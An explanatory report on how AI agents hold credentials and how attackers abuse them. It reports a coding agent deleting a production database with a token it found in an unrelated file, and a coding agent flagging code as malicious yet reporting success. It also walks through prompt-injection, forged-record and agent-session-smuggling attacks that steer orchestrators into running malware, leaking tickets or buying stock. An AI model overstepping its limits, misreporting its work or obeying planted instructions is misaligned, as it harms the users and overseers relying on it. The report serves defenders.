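Unit 42's *Double Agents* describes a similar problem on Google Cloud, where an identity that Google manages had the excess permissions. Unit 42 studied agents on Vertex AI Agent Engine, Google's service for hosting agents. By default, these agents ran under a "service agent", a service account (not an AI agent) that Google uses to give one of its services access to a customer's resources.

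The researchers built and deployed a malicious agent with a tool that contacted the metadata service, an internal address where cloud programs can get information about their machine and temporary credentials for their identity. Whenever someone called the agent, the tool returned the service agent's credentials, which the researchers could then use outside the agent.

With these credentials, they could list every storage bucket in the customer's project and read all the data inside. A bucket is a container for files, which may be anything from website images to database backups. The storage permissions that Unit 42 reports cover only reading and listing, so the demonstration shows that an attacker could steal this data but not that they could alter it.

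The same credentials gave the researchers access to some of Google's own restricted repositories. The researchers downloaded images that form the core of Vertex AI's Reasoning Engine, the software behind the hosted agents, and found other images they had not known existed. Google refused access when they tried the repositories with an ordinary customer identity, which showed that the repositories were not public and that the earlier access had come from the service agent's identity.

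The excess permission also let the researchers into storage that Google manages for the individual deployment. One file there named a restricted internal bucket, which the researchers could not open with these credentials.

### Why broad OAuth scopes did not open Gmail

The agent's machine also had very broad OAuth scopes by default, including Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Drive, which are part of Google's Workspace office software. At first sight, these scopes seem to let anyone with the stolen token read employees' email.

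However, a request to Google succeeds only if both the token's scopes and the permissions of the identity behind it allow it. Scopes determine which Google services the token may be used with, and permissions determine what the identity may do with particular resources. The service agent had the scope for Gmail but, by default, no permission to read anyone's mailbox, so the token could not be used to open one.

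The broad scopes still removed a layer of protection. If an administrator later gave the service agent access to Workspace data, perhaps to make a new feature work, the scopes would not stop an attacker from using that access. Unit 42 reported that customers could not edit these default scopes.

### Google's response

Google revised its documentation to explain which accounts and resources Vertex AI uses. It also recommended "bring your own service account", in which customers replace the default service agent with an account that has only the permissions their agent needs.

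The researchers had also asked whether an attacker could alter the images that Google uses for other customers' agents. Google replied that its controls prevent the service agent from changing production images, so being able to download the images did not allow an attacker to alter them.

Unit 42 adds that Google has changed how its development kit deploys agents, so the researchers' code may no longer work. Unit 42 does not report that Google reduced the service agent's default permissions. SecurityWeek's *Google Addresses Vertex Security Issues After Researchers Weaponize AI Agents* likewise describes Google's response as revised documentation and the recommendation to use a custom account. Customers who keep the default service agent should check what it can currently access instead of assuming Google has fixed the problem.

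### What the demonstrations assume

Both studies were demonstrations, and neither reports real attackers using these permissions. Unit 42's AgentCore attack starts from an already compromised agent, while the Vertex AI research used an agent that was malicious from the start.

These starting points are hard to reach but plausible. A developer might deploy a stranger's published agent that contains hidden hostile code. An attacker might also use prompt injection, but the agent would need a suitable tool, such as one that runs code or can contact any address. An agent whose only tool looks up invoices would be much harder to exploit this way, even with an excessive cloud role.

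### How common excess permissions are

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites findings that 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows had too many permissions and that cloud identities used only 1% of theirs. Both figures come up often in discussions of this problem. They predate the current generation of agents and don't measure agents, but they describe the kinds of accounts and tokens that agents now use.

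The GitHub figure comes from *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows* (Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues, August 2022). A GitHub workflow is a set of automated steps, such as testing new code, that receives a temporary token for the repository. The researchers collected 447,238 workflow files from 213,854 repositories, found through public records of activity between 2019 and July 2021.

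They then checked each file for a `permissions` field and found one in only about 900, or 0.2%. The researchers counted the rest as over-privileged because GitHub's default gave a workflow's token read and write access, and they reasoned that most automated testing and deployment doesn't need to change a repository's code.

The figure therefore measures how many developers left the default in place. The researchers did not work out what each workflow needed, and some workflows legitimately need to write to a repository. Their sample probably overrepresented these workflows, because they looked for repositories where GitHub's automation account had been active. An owner could also have restricted the default in the repository's settings, which a check of the workflow file would miss.

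GitHub (2021) introduced the `permissions` field in April 2021, only three months before the researchers' sampling period for repositories ended, so many of the developers had probably never heard of it. GitHub (2023) later made read-only access the default for new organizations but left existing ones unchanged.

More recent studies give lower figures. *An Empirical Study of Complexity, Heterogeneity, and Compliance of GitHub Actions Workflows* (2025) found that 71.2% of the workflows it examined still had no explicit permissions. But since GitHub's 2023 change, a workflow without explicit permissions may have only read access, so this percentage doesn't measure how many workflows have excess permissions.

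*Granite* (Moazen, Ahmadian and Balliu, 2025) measured excess more directly by comparing the permissions that jobs had with those their steps needed. A job is a group of workflow steps that share one set of permissions. The paper examined 12,915 jobs from 500 workflows in GitHub's most popular repositories and found that 46.3% were over-privileged. In one example, a step that only had to list changed files could also approve pull requests, because a later step in the same job needed to post comments on them. Popular repositories may be better maintained than most, so the rate elsewhere could be higher.

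The 1% figure comes from Microsoft's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report*, which the company published on March 28, 2023, according to Simons's (2023) announcement. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa cite a post that Microsoft (2023) published two days later. The report draws on more than 500 risk assessments across Microsoft's, Amazon's and Google's clouds, and compares the permissions that identities had with those they used. It does not explain how Microsoft chose the organizations or calculated the average. Microsoft used the report to promote its product for managing permissions.

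The average rate of use can be low even when some identities use many permissions. According to the report, the major clouds have more than 40,000 permissions between them, and over half of identities were "super admins" with access to everything. An identity that had all 40,000 permissions and regularly used 400, which is a lot, would score 1%. Over 60% of identities had used none of their permissions in the previous 90 days, which also lowers the average. Some unused permissions are necessary, such as those for restoring a backup after a disaster.

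The percentage varies between editions. Microsoft's *2021 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* (2021) reported that more than 90% of identities used less than 5% of their permissions. Microsoft's *2024 State of Multicloud Security Report* (2024) gave a figure of 2%, based on data from 2023. The editions word their measures differently, so the change from 1% to 2% is weak evidence of improvement.

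Another figure in the 2023 report is more relevant to wildcard roles. In more than 70% of the AWS accounts, at least one virtual machine had access to every storage bucket. Anyone who took over that machine would have had much the same access as Unit 42's researchers had on Vertex AI.

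## Credentials shared between agents

Limiting an agent's role does little good if other agents use the same credential. Two agents that present the same key have the same permissions, whatever their jobs, and the service that receives the key treats them as one client. *The Secrets Agentic AI Leaves Behind* (Winterford, Vakil and colleagues, 2025), a report from the identity-software company Okta, distinguishes between shared and static secrets, though many secrets are both. A secret is shared when more than one user knows it or it is stored in more than one place, and static when it stays valid for a long time without anyone replacing it. A thief can reach more with a shared secret and has longer to use it if it is also static.

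Agents come to depend on shared credentials, or on a shared credential store (any file, database, vault or gateway that holds credentials), in four main ways:

| Pattern | What a thief gets | Whom the service's log names | What stops after revocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several agents use one service account or API key | Every permission that any of those agents needs | The shared account | All agents on the account |
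| Agents on one machine read the same configuration file or environment variables | Every credential stored there | The owner of each key, often a developer | Every agent and script that uses the key |
| A gateway holds the keys for every model provider | The company's accounts with all of those providers | The company, with no sign of which agent called | All agents' calls to the provider concerned |
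| A hosting platform holds many customers' credentials | Access to many companies' data and services | The customer, or the platform's integration | The agents of every customer whose key the platform held |

### Several agents on one account

In the invoice example, the MCP server connects to the database with a service account. Suppose the company adds a worker that issues refunds, which needs to write to the payments table, and another that reports on staff costs, which needs to read salaries. A developer could request two new accounts from the database team, but adding both permissions to the existing account is quicker.

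That account can now read invoices, read salaries and write payments. Each agent has permissions it doesn't need, but the account has no unused permissions, so a tool that searches for them would find nothing wrong. A shared account needs the combined permissions of all its agents, so each agent's excess tends to grow whenever another joins.

A thief who has the account's password can also connect directly to the database, without going through any worker's tools.

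If someone reads the whole salary table, the database log will show the shared account, the time and the query. An investigator then has to work out which agent was responsible. Network addresses may help if the agents connect from different machines, but not if they all go through the same MCP server. Each agent may keep its own log, but a thief who uses the password directly leaves no entry in those logs.

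With separate accounts, a company could tell which agent acted, but not why. Itamar Apelblat, chief executive of Token Security, points out in Help Net Security's *AI agent intent is a starting point, not a security strategy* that a company's security team may have logs of every action but lack the original prompt and the handoffs between agents.

Revoking the shared password stops all three workers. For a planned change, the operator can create a second credential, move the agents to it one at a time and then retire the first. After a theft, the operator must either revoke the password immediately and cause an outage, or leave the thief with access until the last agent has moved. The operator may also not know which agents use the password.

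An expired credential causes the same kind of outage. A network administrator told the password-management company 1Password about a major failure that began when an agent used an expired credential. The cause took a long time to find because "our audit trails for non-human accounts are basically nonexistent right now", according to Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved*.

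### One file for every agent on a machine

Many MCP servers run on a developer's own computer and often get their keys from a configuration file or from environment variables, which are named values that a program receives when it starts. In April 2025, Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* described this arrangement in official servers for GitLab, Google Maps and the Postgres database. Claude Desktop, Anthropic's desktop application, kept its configuration in a file whose permissions let every user and program on a Mac read it. Any keys in the file were unencrypted.

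The security company found similar permissions on conversation logs from the coding programs Cursor and Windsurf. Those logs could contain keys that users had pasted into a chat. A community-made server for the design tool Figma also saved the user's token in a file that, on some systems, other users could change. An attacker could replace the token with one for their own account, where the victim might then save confidential designs.

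Winterford and colleagues checked again in June 2025 and found the same permissions on the default configuration files of Claude Desktop, Cursor and VS Code. Neither check covers the 2026 versions of these programs, which may store keys differently. Some newer MCP servers avoid the problem because they run remotely and let the user sign in through a browser. Atlassian's official server worked this way in 2025, and the local file contained only a reference to the remote service. But most MCP servers still relied on long-lived keys in October 2025, according to GitGuardian, a company that detects leaked credentials.

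Stricter file permissions keep out other users but don't stop one user's agents from reading each other's files. Programs that a developer starts normally run with the developer's rights, so a coding agent can usually open the configuration file that holds the mail agent's key. Malware running under the same account can read it too. Winterford and colleagues name two credential-stealing programs, Vidar and Atomic, that search the folders where these files are kept by default.

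Containers don't necessarily protect a key. The operator still has to pass the key into the container, and anyone who can inspect the container's settings may be able to read it. Trail of Bits researchers recommend the operating system's encrypted credential storage for keys that must stay on the machine.

A stolen configuration file can give a thief access to several unrelated accounts. If the file contains a developer's GitHub token, GitHub will attribute the thief's actions to that developer, just as it does the actions of any agent that uses the token. Revoking the token stops all those agents and any of the developer's scripts that depend on it.

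### The PocketOS deletion

In 2026, a coding agent used a token it had found on a user's machine to delete the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for vehicle-rental companies. Railway, which hosted the database, confirmed the central facts without naming the customer. No attacker was involved. The agent deleted the storage volume that held the database, according to Abdelwahab in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

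A fuller account from PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, appears in Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing*. The agent was running in Cursor on Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task, it encountered a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a volume. It looked for a token that would allow this and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane said that he had created the token to add and remove web domains, and that Railway had not warned him the token could also delete data.

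Railway offered tokens for a single project, a workspace (a group of projects) or the user's whole account. This token covered the whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice clear, and that the easiest route gave more access than the work required.

A narrower token would have helped only if Crane had chosen the right limits. The agent could not have deleted the production volume with a token that covered only the test environment. But these token types limit which projects a token covers, and Abdelwahab describes limits on actions only for Railway's OAuth connections. If Crane had made a token to manage the production project's domains, the agent could probably still have used it to delete the database.

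Railway's system treated the agent's request as valid and handled it like any command from a person or script. Users had 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made through Railway's website, but deletions made through the API took effect immediately. Railway recovered the data and has since added the same 48-hour delay to the API. It also recommends its remote MCP server, which uses short-lived tokens and leaves none on the user's disk.

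### How common hard-coded credentials are

The network administrator was one of 1,000 security and engineering staff at large American companies whom 1Password surveyed in May and June 2026. Help Net Security reports that about a quarter of the developers hard-coded credentials, writing them directly into scripts or configuration files, and that 40% let agents keep access to systems and secrets after the task was over.

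Among developers who used agents, 33% said their company had suffered a breach or security incident tied to non-human identities with too many permissions. Non-human identities also include ordinary service accounts, so the figure doesn't show how many incidents involved agents.

Token Security studied chatbots that can take actions in other systems and found that 51% of their external actions used hard-coded credentials instead of OAuth. It also found that 65.4% of the chatbots had never been used since they were created, yet their credentials still worked. A company could revoke those credentials without interrupting any work, unless another agent also used them.

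Both companies sell remedies for these problems, and 1Password is developing a system that ties each credential to a particular agent and to the person who authorized it. Their figures also measure hard-coding rather than sharing. A hard-coded key may belong to only one agent, although it is easy to copy into another.

Apelblat says people use fixed keys because they are the quickest way to make a demonstration work, and because the business users who build many of these chatbots often know only about passwords and API keys. Developers may also have no better choice. Winterford and colleagues examined third-party plugins for Microsoft Security Copilot, an assistant for security teams, and found that 75% supported API keys, 20% supported a username and password, and only 5% supported OAuth.

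### A gateway with every provider's key

A company that uses models from several providers needs a key for each provider. It can copy those keys to every agent, or it can keep them in a gateway, a server that receives the agents' requests and forwards them with the right key. LiteLLM, a popular open-source gateway, issues "virtual keys" that agents present instead of a provider's real key.

If the company gives each agent its own virtual key, it can tell the agents apart at the gateway and cut one off without stopping the others. If all the agents share one virtual key, it can't tell them apart there. Either way, the provider sees only the key stored in the gateway, so revoking that key stops every agent that relies on it.

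In April 2026, LiteLLM's developers disclosed a serious flaw, CVE-2026-42208, in the step that checks virtual keys. To check a key, the gateway looks it up in a database. OSV's *CVE-2026-42208* (2026) explains that the gateway inserted the caller's text into the database query instead of passing it separately. An attacker could therefore send text that the database ran as part of the query (SQL injection). The attacker needed no valid key, because the query ran before the gateway decided whether to admit the caller.

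The flaw affected versions 1.81.16 through 1.83.6, and the developers released a fix before they published their advisory. Dholakia and Jaffer, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, say in *Security Update* that the practical effect depended on factors such as whether untrusted users could reach the gateway and what its database contained.

The security company Sysdig soon observed attempts to exploit the flaw. In Clark (2026), in *CVE-2026-42208*, the company's director of threat research reports that the attacker targeted three tables:

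- The first table held the virtual keys, including the master key for the gateway.
- The second held the credentials for the model providers.
- The third held the gateway's configuration, which typically includes the master key and the details for connecting to the database.

The attacker ignored the tables of users and teams. After a query with a lowercase table name returned nothing, the attacker tried again with LiteLLM's exact capitalization. Clark takes this as a sign that the attacker had studied the software's database structure or had help from a language model.

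The first attempt came 36 hours and seven minutes after GitHub listed the flaw in its global advisory database on April 24. LiteLLM's developers had published the advisory in their own repository on April 20, so anyone watching that page had more than five days to prepare. But many companies rely on automatic alerts from the global database, which left them much less time to install the fix.

Sysdig did not see the attacker use any stolen keys, and Clark does not claim that the attempt succeeded. The evidence of later attacks is stronger. The US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its catalog of exploited vulnerabilities on May 8, according to MITRE's *CVE-2026-42208* (2026). The listing does not show how many gateways attackers entered or whether they used the providers' keys.

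Attackers have stolen credentials from LiteLLM gateways. In one case described by Microsoft (2026), they took control of a gateway and collected credentials from its environment variables, including those for model providers. A separate LiteLLM flaw, CVE-2026-42271, let any authenticated user run commands on the gateway's machine, and CISA listed it as exploited in June, according to The Hacker News' *LiteLLM Flaw CVE-2026-42271 Exploited in the Wild, Chains to Unauthenticated RCE* (2026). An attacker who steals one agent's virtual key may be able to use a flaw like this to reach the real keys behind it, so giving each agent a separate virtual key protects the real keys only if the gateway is secure.

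### The Smithery demonstration

Hosting platforms extend the problem across many companies. Smithery runs MCP servers for outside developers, who submit their code through GitHub. Smithery's system then builds each project into a container image and runs it. In June 2025, GitGuardian's researchers used a test project to gain control of the applications in Smithery's hosting account:

1. Every project had a settings file that named the folder to use for the build. Smithery accepted any location, even one outside the project.
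2. The researchers chose the folder above their project, which turned out to be the home directory of the account that ran the builds. The build process copied its contents to a place where the researchers' code could read them and send them out.
3. One of the files contained a token for Fly.io, the cloud company that hosted Smithery's applications. The build machine needed the token for Fly.io's container registry.
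4. The same token also worked for the Fly.io service that controls running machines. It gave the researchers access to 3,243 applications and let them run commands with full administrator rights.
5. On one hosted MCP server, the researchers recorded incoming traffic and found a client's API key for the Brave search service.

Most of the 3,243 applications were MCP servers, but some ran parts of Smithery's own infrastructure. The researchers captured a key on only one server, to show that it was possible. They estimate that an attacker who did the same on the others could have stolen thousands of customers' secrets for hundreds of services.

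The path error exposed files on a build machine, and the token's excess permissions made that leak enough to control the platform. Fly.io used one type of credential for both the registry and the machines, so only the permissions that Smithery gave the identity behind the token could keep access to the two separate. A token limited to the registry would not have let an attacker run commands on the live servers, though it could still have caused serious harm if it let the attacker replace images that servers would later run.

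If a thief had used the captured key, the request would have appeared to Brave to come from the key's owner. Smithery could not have solved that by changing its own token, because the customer's key would still have worked. Each affected customer would have had to replace the keys they had sent through the platform.

GitGuardian reported the problem on June 13. Smithery replaced the token and released a partial fix the next day, then completed the fix on June 15. GitGuardian found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

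### The Salesloft Drift theft

In the Salesloft Drift case, attackers stole credentials from a shared store. Drift was an AI chat agent that companies could connect to their Salesforce accounts, where they kept customer records. Salesloft, the company behind Drift, held the OAuth tokens for these connections. According to McDermott's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, attackers entered Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025 and stole the tokens. Because they took the tokens from Salesloft, they did not need to manipulate the chat agent.

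Google investigators Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the attackers used the tokens to export large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts from August 8 to at least August 18. The attackers then searched the data for passwords, Amazon access keys and tokens for the data platform Snowflake. The investigators believe the main purpose of the theft was to find such credentials. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 organizations that might have been affected.

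The attackers had also stolen tokens for Drift's email feature, and on August 9 they used them to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. The tokens gave access only to accounts that customers had specifically connected to Drift, so the attackers could not use them to read anyone else's mail at those companies.

Salesforce could not tell the thieves from Drift by the tokens alone, because the tokens were genuine. Larsen and colleagues told companies to check the activity of the account that Drift used, and to look for the attackers' network addresses and the names of their software. These clues helped because the attackers had connected from outside Drift, but the same clues would not have shown which of several agents inside Drift had made a request.

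On August 20, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every active Drift token. This cut off the attackers but also disconnected Drift from Salesforce for all customers, including those whose data had not been taken.

### The October 2026 attack on Railway

Another theft affected Railway's customers in October 2026, and it began much like the Smithery demonstration. According to *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026), an attacker exploited an unknown flaw in Railway's build system and took a credential meant only for completing builds. An internal scheduling system also accepted this credential, which exposed records of other customers' builds and some of the secrets in them. The attacker also used the credential to get a copy of Railway's source code.

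The attacker used the code to find a misconfigured identity in the system that deploys Railway's software, then used that identity to reach a machine with a credential that could decrypt customers' environment variables, according to iTnews' *App hoster Railway attackers ran up US$740,000 on stolen AI keys*. The attacker decrypted variables from at most 1.85% of workspaces, or about 100,000, and searched them for names that matched AI providers' keys. Thieves then ran up an estimated US$740,000 in charges on the stolen keys.

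To contain the damage, Railway had to do more than change its own credentials. It invalidated every user's session and token and stopped customers' builds twice. UA.News' *Railway urges users to rotate secret keys after cyberattack* reports that it also urged all customers to replace their keys, including the large majority whose variables the attacker had not decrypted.

### The case for central vaults

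Railway, Smithery and LiteLLM all brought many credentials together in one system. Security teams still often recommend a central vault, a service that stores secrets and gives them to approved programs, because the usual alternative is to leave copies in scattered files. If a company has copied a key into twelve configuration files, a thief can steal it from any of them, and someone must then find and change all twelve. With a vault, the company can replace the key in one place and record which programs fetched it.

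A vault's protection against a compromised agent depends on its access rules. Suppose ten agents each need five different credentials, and the company puts all 50 in one vault. An attacker who takes over one agent gets all 50 if every agent can read the whole vault, but only five if each agent can read only its own. A vault without per-agent rules is little better than a shared configuration file, although it may have stronger encryption and better logs.

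In either design, an attacker who controls the vault gets all 50. Encryption helps if someone copies the stored data without the means to decrypt it. It did not protect Railway's customers, because the attacker reached a machine that could decrypt their variables. The hosting platform Vercel lacked this protection for variables that customers had not marked as sensitive. Attackers exposed some customers' variables in a breach that Vercel disclosed in April 2026, according to Trend Micro.

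Separate access rules achieve little if the agents fetch the same credential. The vault's log might show that the invoice worker and the refund worker both collected the database password on Monday. If someone misuses the account on Tuesday, the database log records only the account, and revoking the password stops both workers. Each agent needs its own credential as well as its own access rule. A thief who copies a credential can still use it until it expires or someone revokes it, which is why short-lived tokens are useful.

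Some agent software makes vaults difficult to use. Winterford and colleagues found MCP configurations that worked only if the key was stored in the file as plaintext. A company might keep the original key in a well-protected vault and still have exposed copies on its developers' laptops.

A central store has to be harder to break into than the scattered files it replaces, because a successful attack on it does far more damage. Clark recommends keeping LiteLLM gateways on an internal network, or behind another server that verifies each client, instead of exposing them directly to the internet. A company can also run separate vaults for test and production agents. Two vaults take more work to maintain, but an attacker who breaks into the test vault does not get the production credentials.

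## Orchestrators that hold administrator tokens

An orchestrator can hold nearly as much authority in a single token as a vault holds in many credentials. An administrator token permits almost every action in a system, usually including changes to other accounts. If the orchestrator in the invoice example had such a token for the company's business software, it could read the payroll, issue refunds and create new users, none of which its job requires.

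Developers have practical reasons for granting this much access. The orchestrator must be able to start any worker's task, and one broad token saves developers from asking another team for more access whenever a pilot fails because a permission is missing. When the pilot becomes the production system, the token tends to stay, because replacing it takes work and might break something.

An article in The Hacker News, contributed by the security vendor Wing Security, describes the same habit at companies that deploy one agent for a whole department. To avoid friction, they grant the agent broad permissions, often through long-lived credentials, so it has more access than any single employee would need.

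However, permission to start a task is different from permission to carry it out. The orchestrator in the invoice example only sends the task, so it needs no access to the database. It could still misuse the workers by sending them bad tasks, as an attacker could with AgentCore's permission to call any agent. But each worker's limits would apply, whereas an administrator token lets the orchestrator bypass those limits.

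### A compromised orchestrator

An attacker who injects instructions into the orchestrator can make it use any of its tools with administrator rights. If the attacker can run code in the surrounding program, they can copy the token and no longer need the model. The attacker can also use the orchestrator to control other agents. *MADBench* (2026), a security benchmark for systems in which several agents debate an answer, found that a compromised orchestrator could easily divert the agents from their normal behavior.

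Administrator rights also let an attacker create access that outlasts the token. CX Today's *AppOmni Uncovers Agentic AI Security Vulnerability in ServiceNow’s API and Agents* describes a flaw in ServiceNow, a platform companies use to manage IT requests and other internal work. Attackers could impersonate a user and run one of the platform's built-in agents, which could create records in any database table. If they impersonated an administrator, they could have the agent create a new account, give it the administrator role and reset its password.

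That agent was not an orchestrator, but an orchestrator with the same rights would give an attacker the same opportunity. Revoking the orchestrator's token afterwards would not remove the new account.

### How a worker's output steers the orchestrator

An attacker often can't reach the orchestrator directly. The workers read the web pages, emails and files, and the orchestrator reads their reports and decides what to do next. Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, showed that this is enough for an attack:

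1. A user asks the system to show the contents of a file that came from the attacker.
2. The orchestrator tells its file-reading agent to open the file.
3. The file contains a fake error message, which claims that the file can be read only by running it as a program.
4. The file-reading agent passes the message on as the result of its work.
5. The orchestrator tries to solve the apparent problem and tells a code-running agent to run the file. The program in it gives the attacker remote control of the computer.

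The file-reading agent doesn't need permission to run code. It reports what it found, and the orchestrator then uses an agent that has that permission. Triedman and colleagues identify this as Hardy's confused deputy problem. The attacker's request reaches the orchestrator as the output of a trusted worker.

The researchers tested three open-source multi-agent frameworks with near-default settings. The systems ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash, but CrewAI worked only with the OpenAI models. The researchers ran each variant of the attack ten times and changed the code-running agent to record attempts to run the hostile program instead of executing it. The table gives average success rates across models.

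| Framework and method of coordination | Attack through a web page | Attack through a local file | Older prompt injection methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One orchestrator | 58% | 67% | 0% |
| AutoGen, Selector orchestrator | 64% | 70% | No result |
| AutoGen, agents in a fixed order | 58% | 77% | 1% |
| CrewAI, default orchestrator | 53% | 58% | 0% |
| MetaGPT, Data Interpreter | 45% | 3% | 0% |

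The third system ran its agents in a fixed order, with no orchestrator choosing the next one, yet the web attack succeeded about as often. These averages differ from the simple means of the figures for each model, which are about 77% for the fixed-order system and 67% and 70% for the two AutoGen orchestrators. On either calculation, central coordination gave little protection.

Refusals by individual models also gave little protection. When a user directly asked for malicious code to be run, GPT-4o refused 72% of the time and never completed the request. In the web attack on Magentic-One, the same model ran the malicious code in 58% of trials. In several CrewAI trials, the coding agent recognized the code as malicious and wrote a warning beside it, but reported success to the orchestrator. The orchestrator then ordered the agent to run the code.

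All four models date from 2024, so the percentages are out of date. But the structure that Triedman and colleagues attacked is still in use, and later researchers have tested it with newer models.

### Tests on current products

*Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (Wang and Mannby, 2026) tested Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It gave each product a folder of records about fictional events and asked 180 questions, each with two possible answers. The folder contained the genuine record and one or more forgeries supporting the wrong answer. Every forgery had two visible faults: it was dated earlier than the record it claimed to correct, and it lacked a catalogue line that all the genuine records had.

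In Claude Code, the orchestrator ran on Opus 5 and the workers on the weaker Haiku 4.5. Codex used GPT-5.6 Sol with the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra. One attack used a note from a supposed senior archivist, and the other used five forged documents of several kinds. The table shows how many of the 180 questions led to the forged answer.

| Product and forgery | Orchestrator reads the files | Weaker model reads them alone | Orchestrator delegates to the weaker model | Orchestrator delegates to an equal model |
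|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, archivist's note | 1 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code, five documents | 1 | 136 | 75 | 0 |
| Codex, archivist's note | 0 | 58 | 44 | 1 |

Delegation did no harm when the worker was as strong as the orchestrator, or when the folder contained no forgeries. The errors came from having a weaker model read the folder, which operators have a financial reason to do.

In the Claude Code test with five documents, the worker's report mentioned the forgery's missing provenance in only 96 of 180 trials. The orchestrator gave the forged answer in 21 of those 96 trials and in 54 of the other 84. This is only a correlation, and Wang and Mannby found no such link in the test with the archivist's note. They also suggest that delegation gives the orchestrator fewer chances to check the evidence, since it made about half as many tool calls when it delegated.

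A strong orchestrator can still be fooled by a forged record. When the forgery was a notice that the earlier record had been amended, Codex's orchestrator accepted it in 172 of 180 trials, with no worker involved. However, explicit instructions aimed at automated readers failed wherever Wang and Mannby tried them, and the forged-record attack did not work in a code repository, where checking a claim takes a single search.

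The experiment measured wrong answers rather than harmful tool calls, and the researchers forced the orchestrators to delegate. But a wrong answer matters more when the orchestrator has permission to act on it. If an attacker forges a note saying that a customer has settled a debt, and a worker reports it, an orchestrator with an administrator token could cancel the invoice even though the attacker gave it no instructions.

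Other recent tests involve instructions and data theft. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) tested attacks on a system of six agents. Injections sent from one agent to another succeeded 31% of the time, and attacks that spread through the orchestrator succeeded 28% of the time. The orchestrator attacks had the largest effect per success because compromising one agent led the whole system to fail.

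*OMNI-LEAK* (2026) tried to extract private data through an orchestrator that managed a database agent and a notification agent. It also tested a larger system, a smaller one and the database agent alone. GPT-4.1-mini was vulnerable in all four arrangements, but most models were vulnerable in some and resistant in others, with no clear pattern. An operator who has tested each agent separately therefore still has to test the assembled system with the credentials it will use in production.

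### The unauthorized stock purchase

In those attacks, the attacker's text manipulated legitimate workers. A worker can also be malicious from the start, especially if another company runs it. In October 2025, Unit 42 published a demonstration of this, called "agent session smuggling". It used two agents that communicated through Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that lets agents from different organizations work together. The researchers built the agents with Google's Agent Development Kit, according to eSecurity Planet's *When AI Agents Go Rogue*.

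A user's financial assistant delegated requests for market news to a malicious research assistant. In the first test, the research assistant responded with a series of harmless-looking questions. The financial assistant gradually disclosed its instructions, its list of tools and the user's earlier conversation in its answers.

In the second test, the research assistant sent extra instructions before it returned the news. The financial assistant followed them and bought ten shares with its own stock-buying tool. A user of an ordinary chat program would probably have seen only the news summary, although the assistant's activity log recorded the purchase.

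Unit 42 had not seen criminals use the attack and did not consider it a flaw in A2A. The second test also assumed that the attacker already knew which tools the financial assistant had. The risk is lower where one administrator controls every agent, because an outsider then has to compromise an existing worker agent instead of offering their own.

The purchase was possible only because the assistant could trade without anyone's approval. Unit 42's main recommendation is to require confirmation through a separate channel that the model cannot influence, such as a notification on the user's phone. Confirmation in the chat would be weaker because the model writes what the user reads there.

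*Control the Chain, Secure the System* (Kolhe, 2026) gives a different account, in which the research agent inherits access to the stock-buying tool. In Unit 42's own account, the research agent never had that access and prompted the financial assistant to use the tool. The two accounts call for different fixes, because giving the research agent fewer permissions would not have prevented the purchase Unit 42 describes.

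### Passing full authority to a worker

Kolhe's version describes a real design error. An orchestrator can send its own token along with a task, so that a worker asked to summarize a document also receives permission to delete it. Anyone who gets code running in the worker can do everything the orchestrator was allowed to do. An attacker can therefore target whichever worker is easiest to compromise instead of the orchestrator.

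Surapani and colleagues observe that agents often keep the same authority when the task shrinks at each handoff. They argue that a retrieval agent asked to summarize should not inherit write permission. Reducing the token's permissions at each handoff, known as attenuation, would prevent this.

Copies of a token also make an attack harder to stop. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that workers can keep running after someone shuts down the orchestrator that started them. If those workers hold the orchestrator's token, shutting down the orchestrator does not revoke their access.

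ServiceNow's agents passed on authority through the user's identity instead of a token. When an agent in Now Assist, the platform's AI system, cannot finish a job, it can get help from other agents. A component called the Orchestrator searches the agent's team for the most suitable one. By default, agents deployed to the same chat channel joined one team and could discover each other. They ran with the rights of the user who started the conversation, unless the company configured them otherwise.

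AppOmni, a security company, showed in 2025 what an attacker could do with these settings. Aaron Costello, who led the research, set up two agents that only an administrator could use. One categorized support tickets, and the other could read, create and change records. He then opened a ticket as an ordinary user who was not allowed to read other people's tickets.

The ordinary user's ticket contained instructions for any agent that read it to copy the contents of a confidential ticket into the user's ticket, or to find another agent if it could not do so itself. When the administrator asked the first agent to handle the user's ticket, the system recruited the record-management agent, which copied the confidential text into that ticket, where the user could read it.

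The attack worked with ServiceNow's prompt injection protection switched on. In other tests, Costello got an agent to give a malicious user the administrator role. The ordinary user had no access to either agent and supplied only text. The recruited agent received all of the administrator's authority for what should have been a simple sorting job.

According to AppOmni, ServiceNow replied that the behavior was intended and updated its documentation. Costello told The Hacker News (2025) that the discovery was alarming because it was "expected behavior as defined by certain default configuration options". He recommends that companies require user approval for each call to a powerful tool and put agents on separate teams so that a ticket-sorting agent cannot recruit one that edits records. AppOmni sells a product that monitors these agents.

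### A bot with a collaborator's account

Lisichkin (2026), in *I'll Just Call You*, found a similar problem in the public GitHub repository for Google's Agent Development Kit. One agent sorted proposed changes from anyone and had three tools, for reading a proposal, adding a label and posting a comment. A second agent reviewed code and started only when someone with trusted status in the repository mentioned it in a comment.

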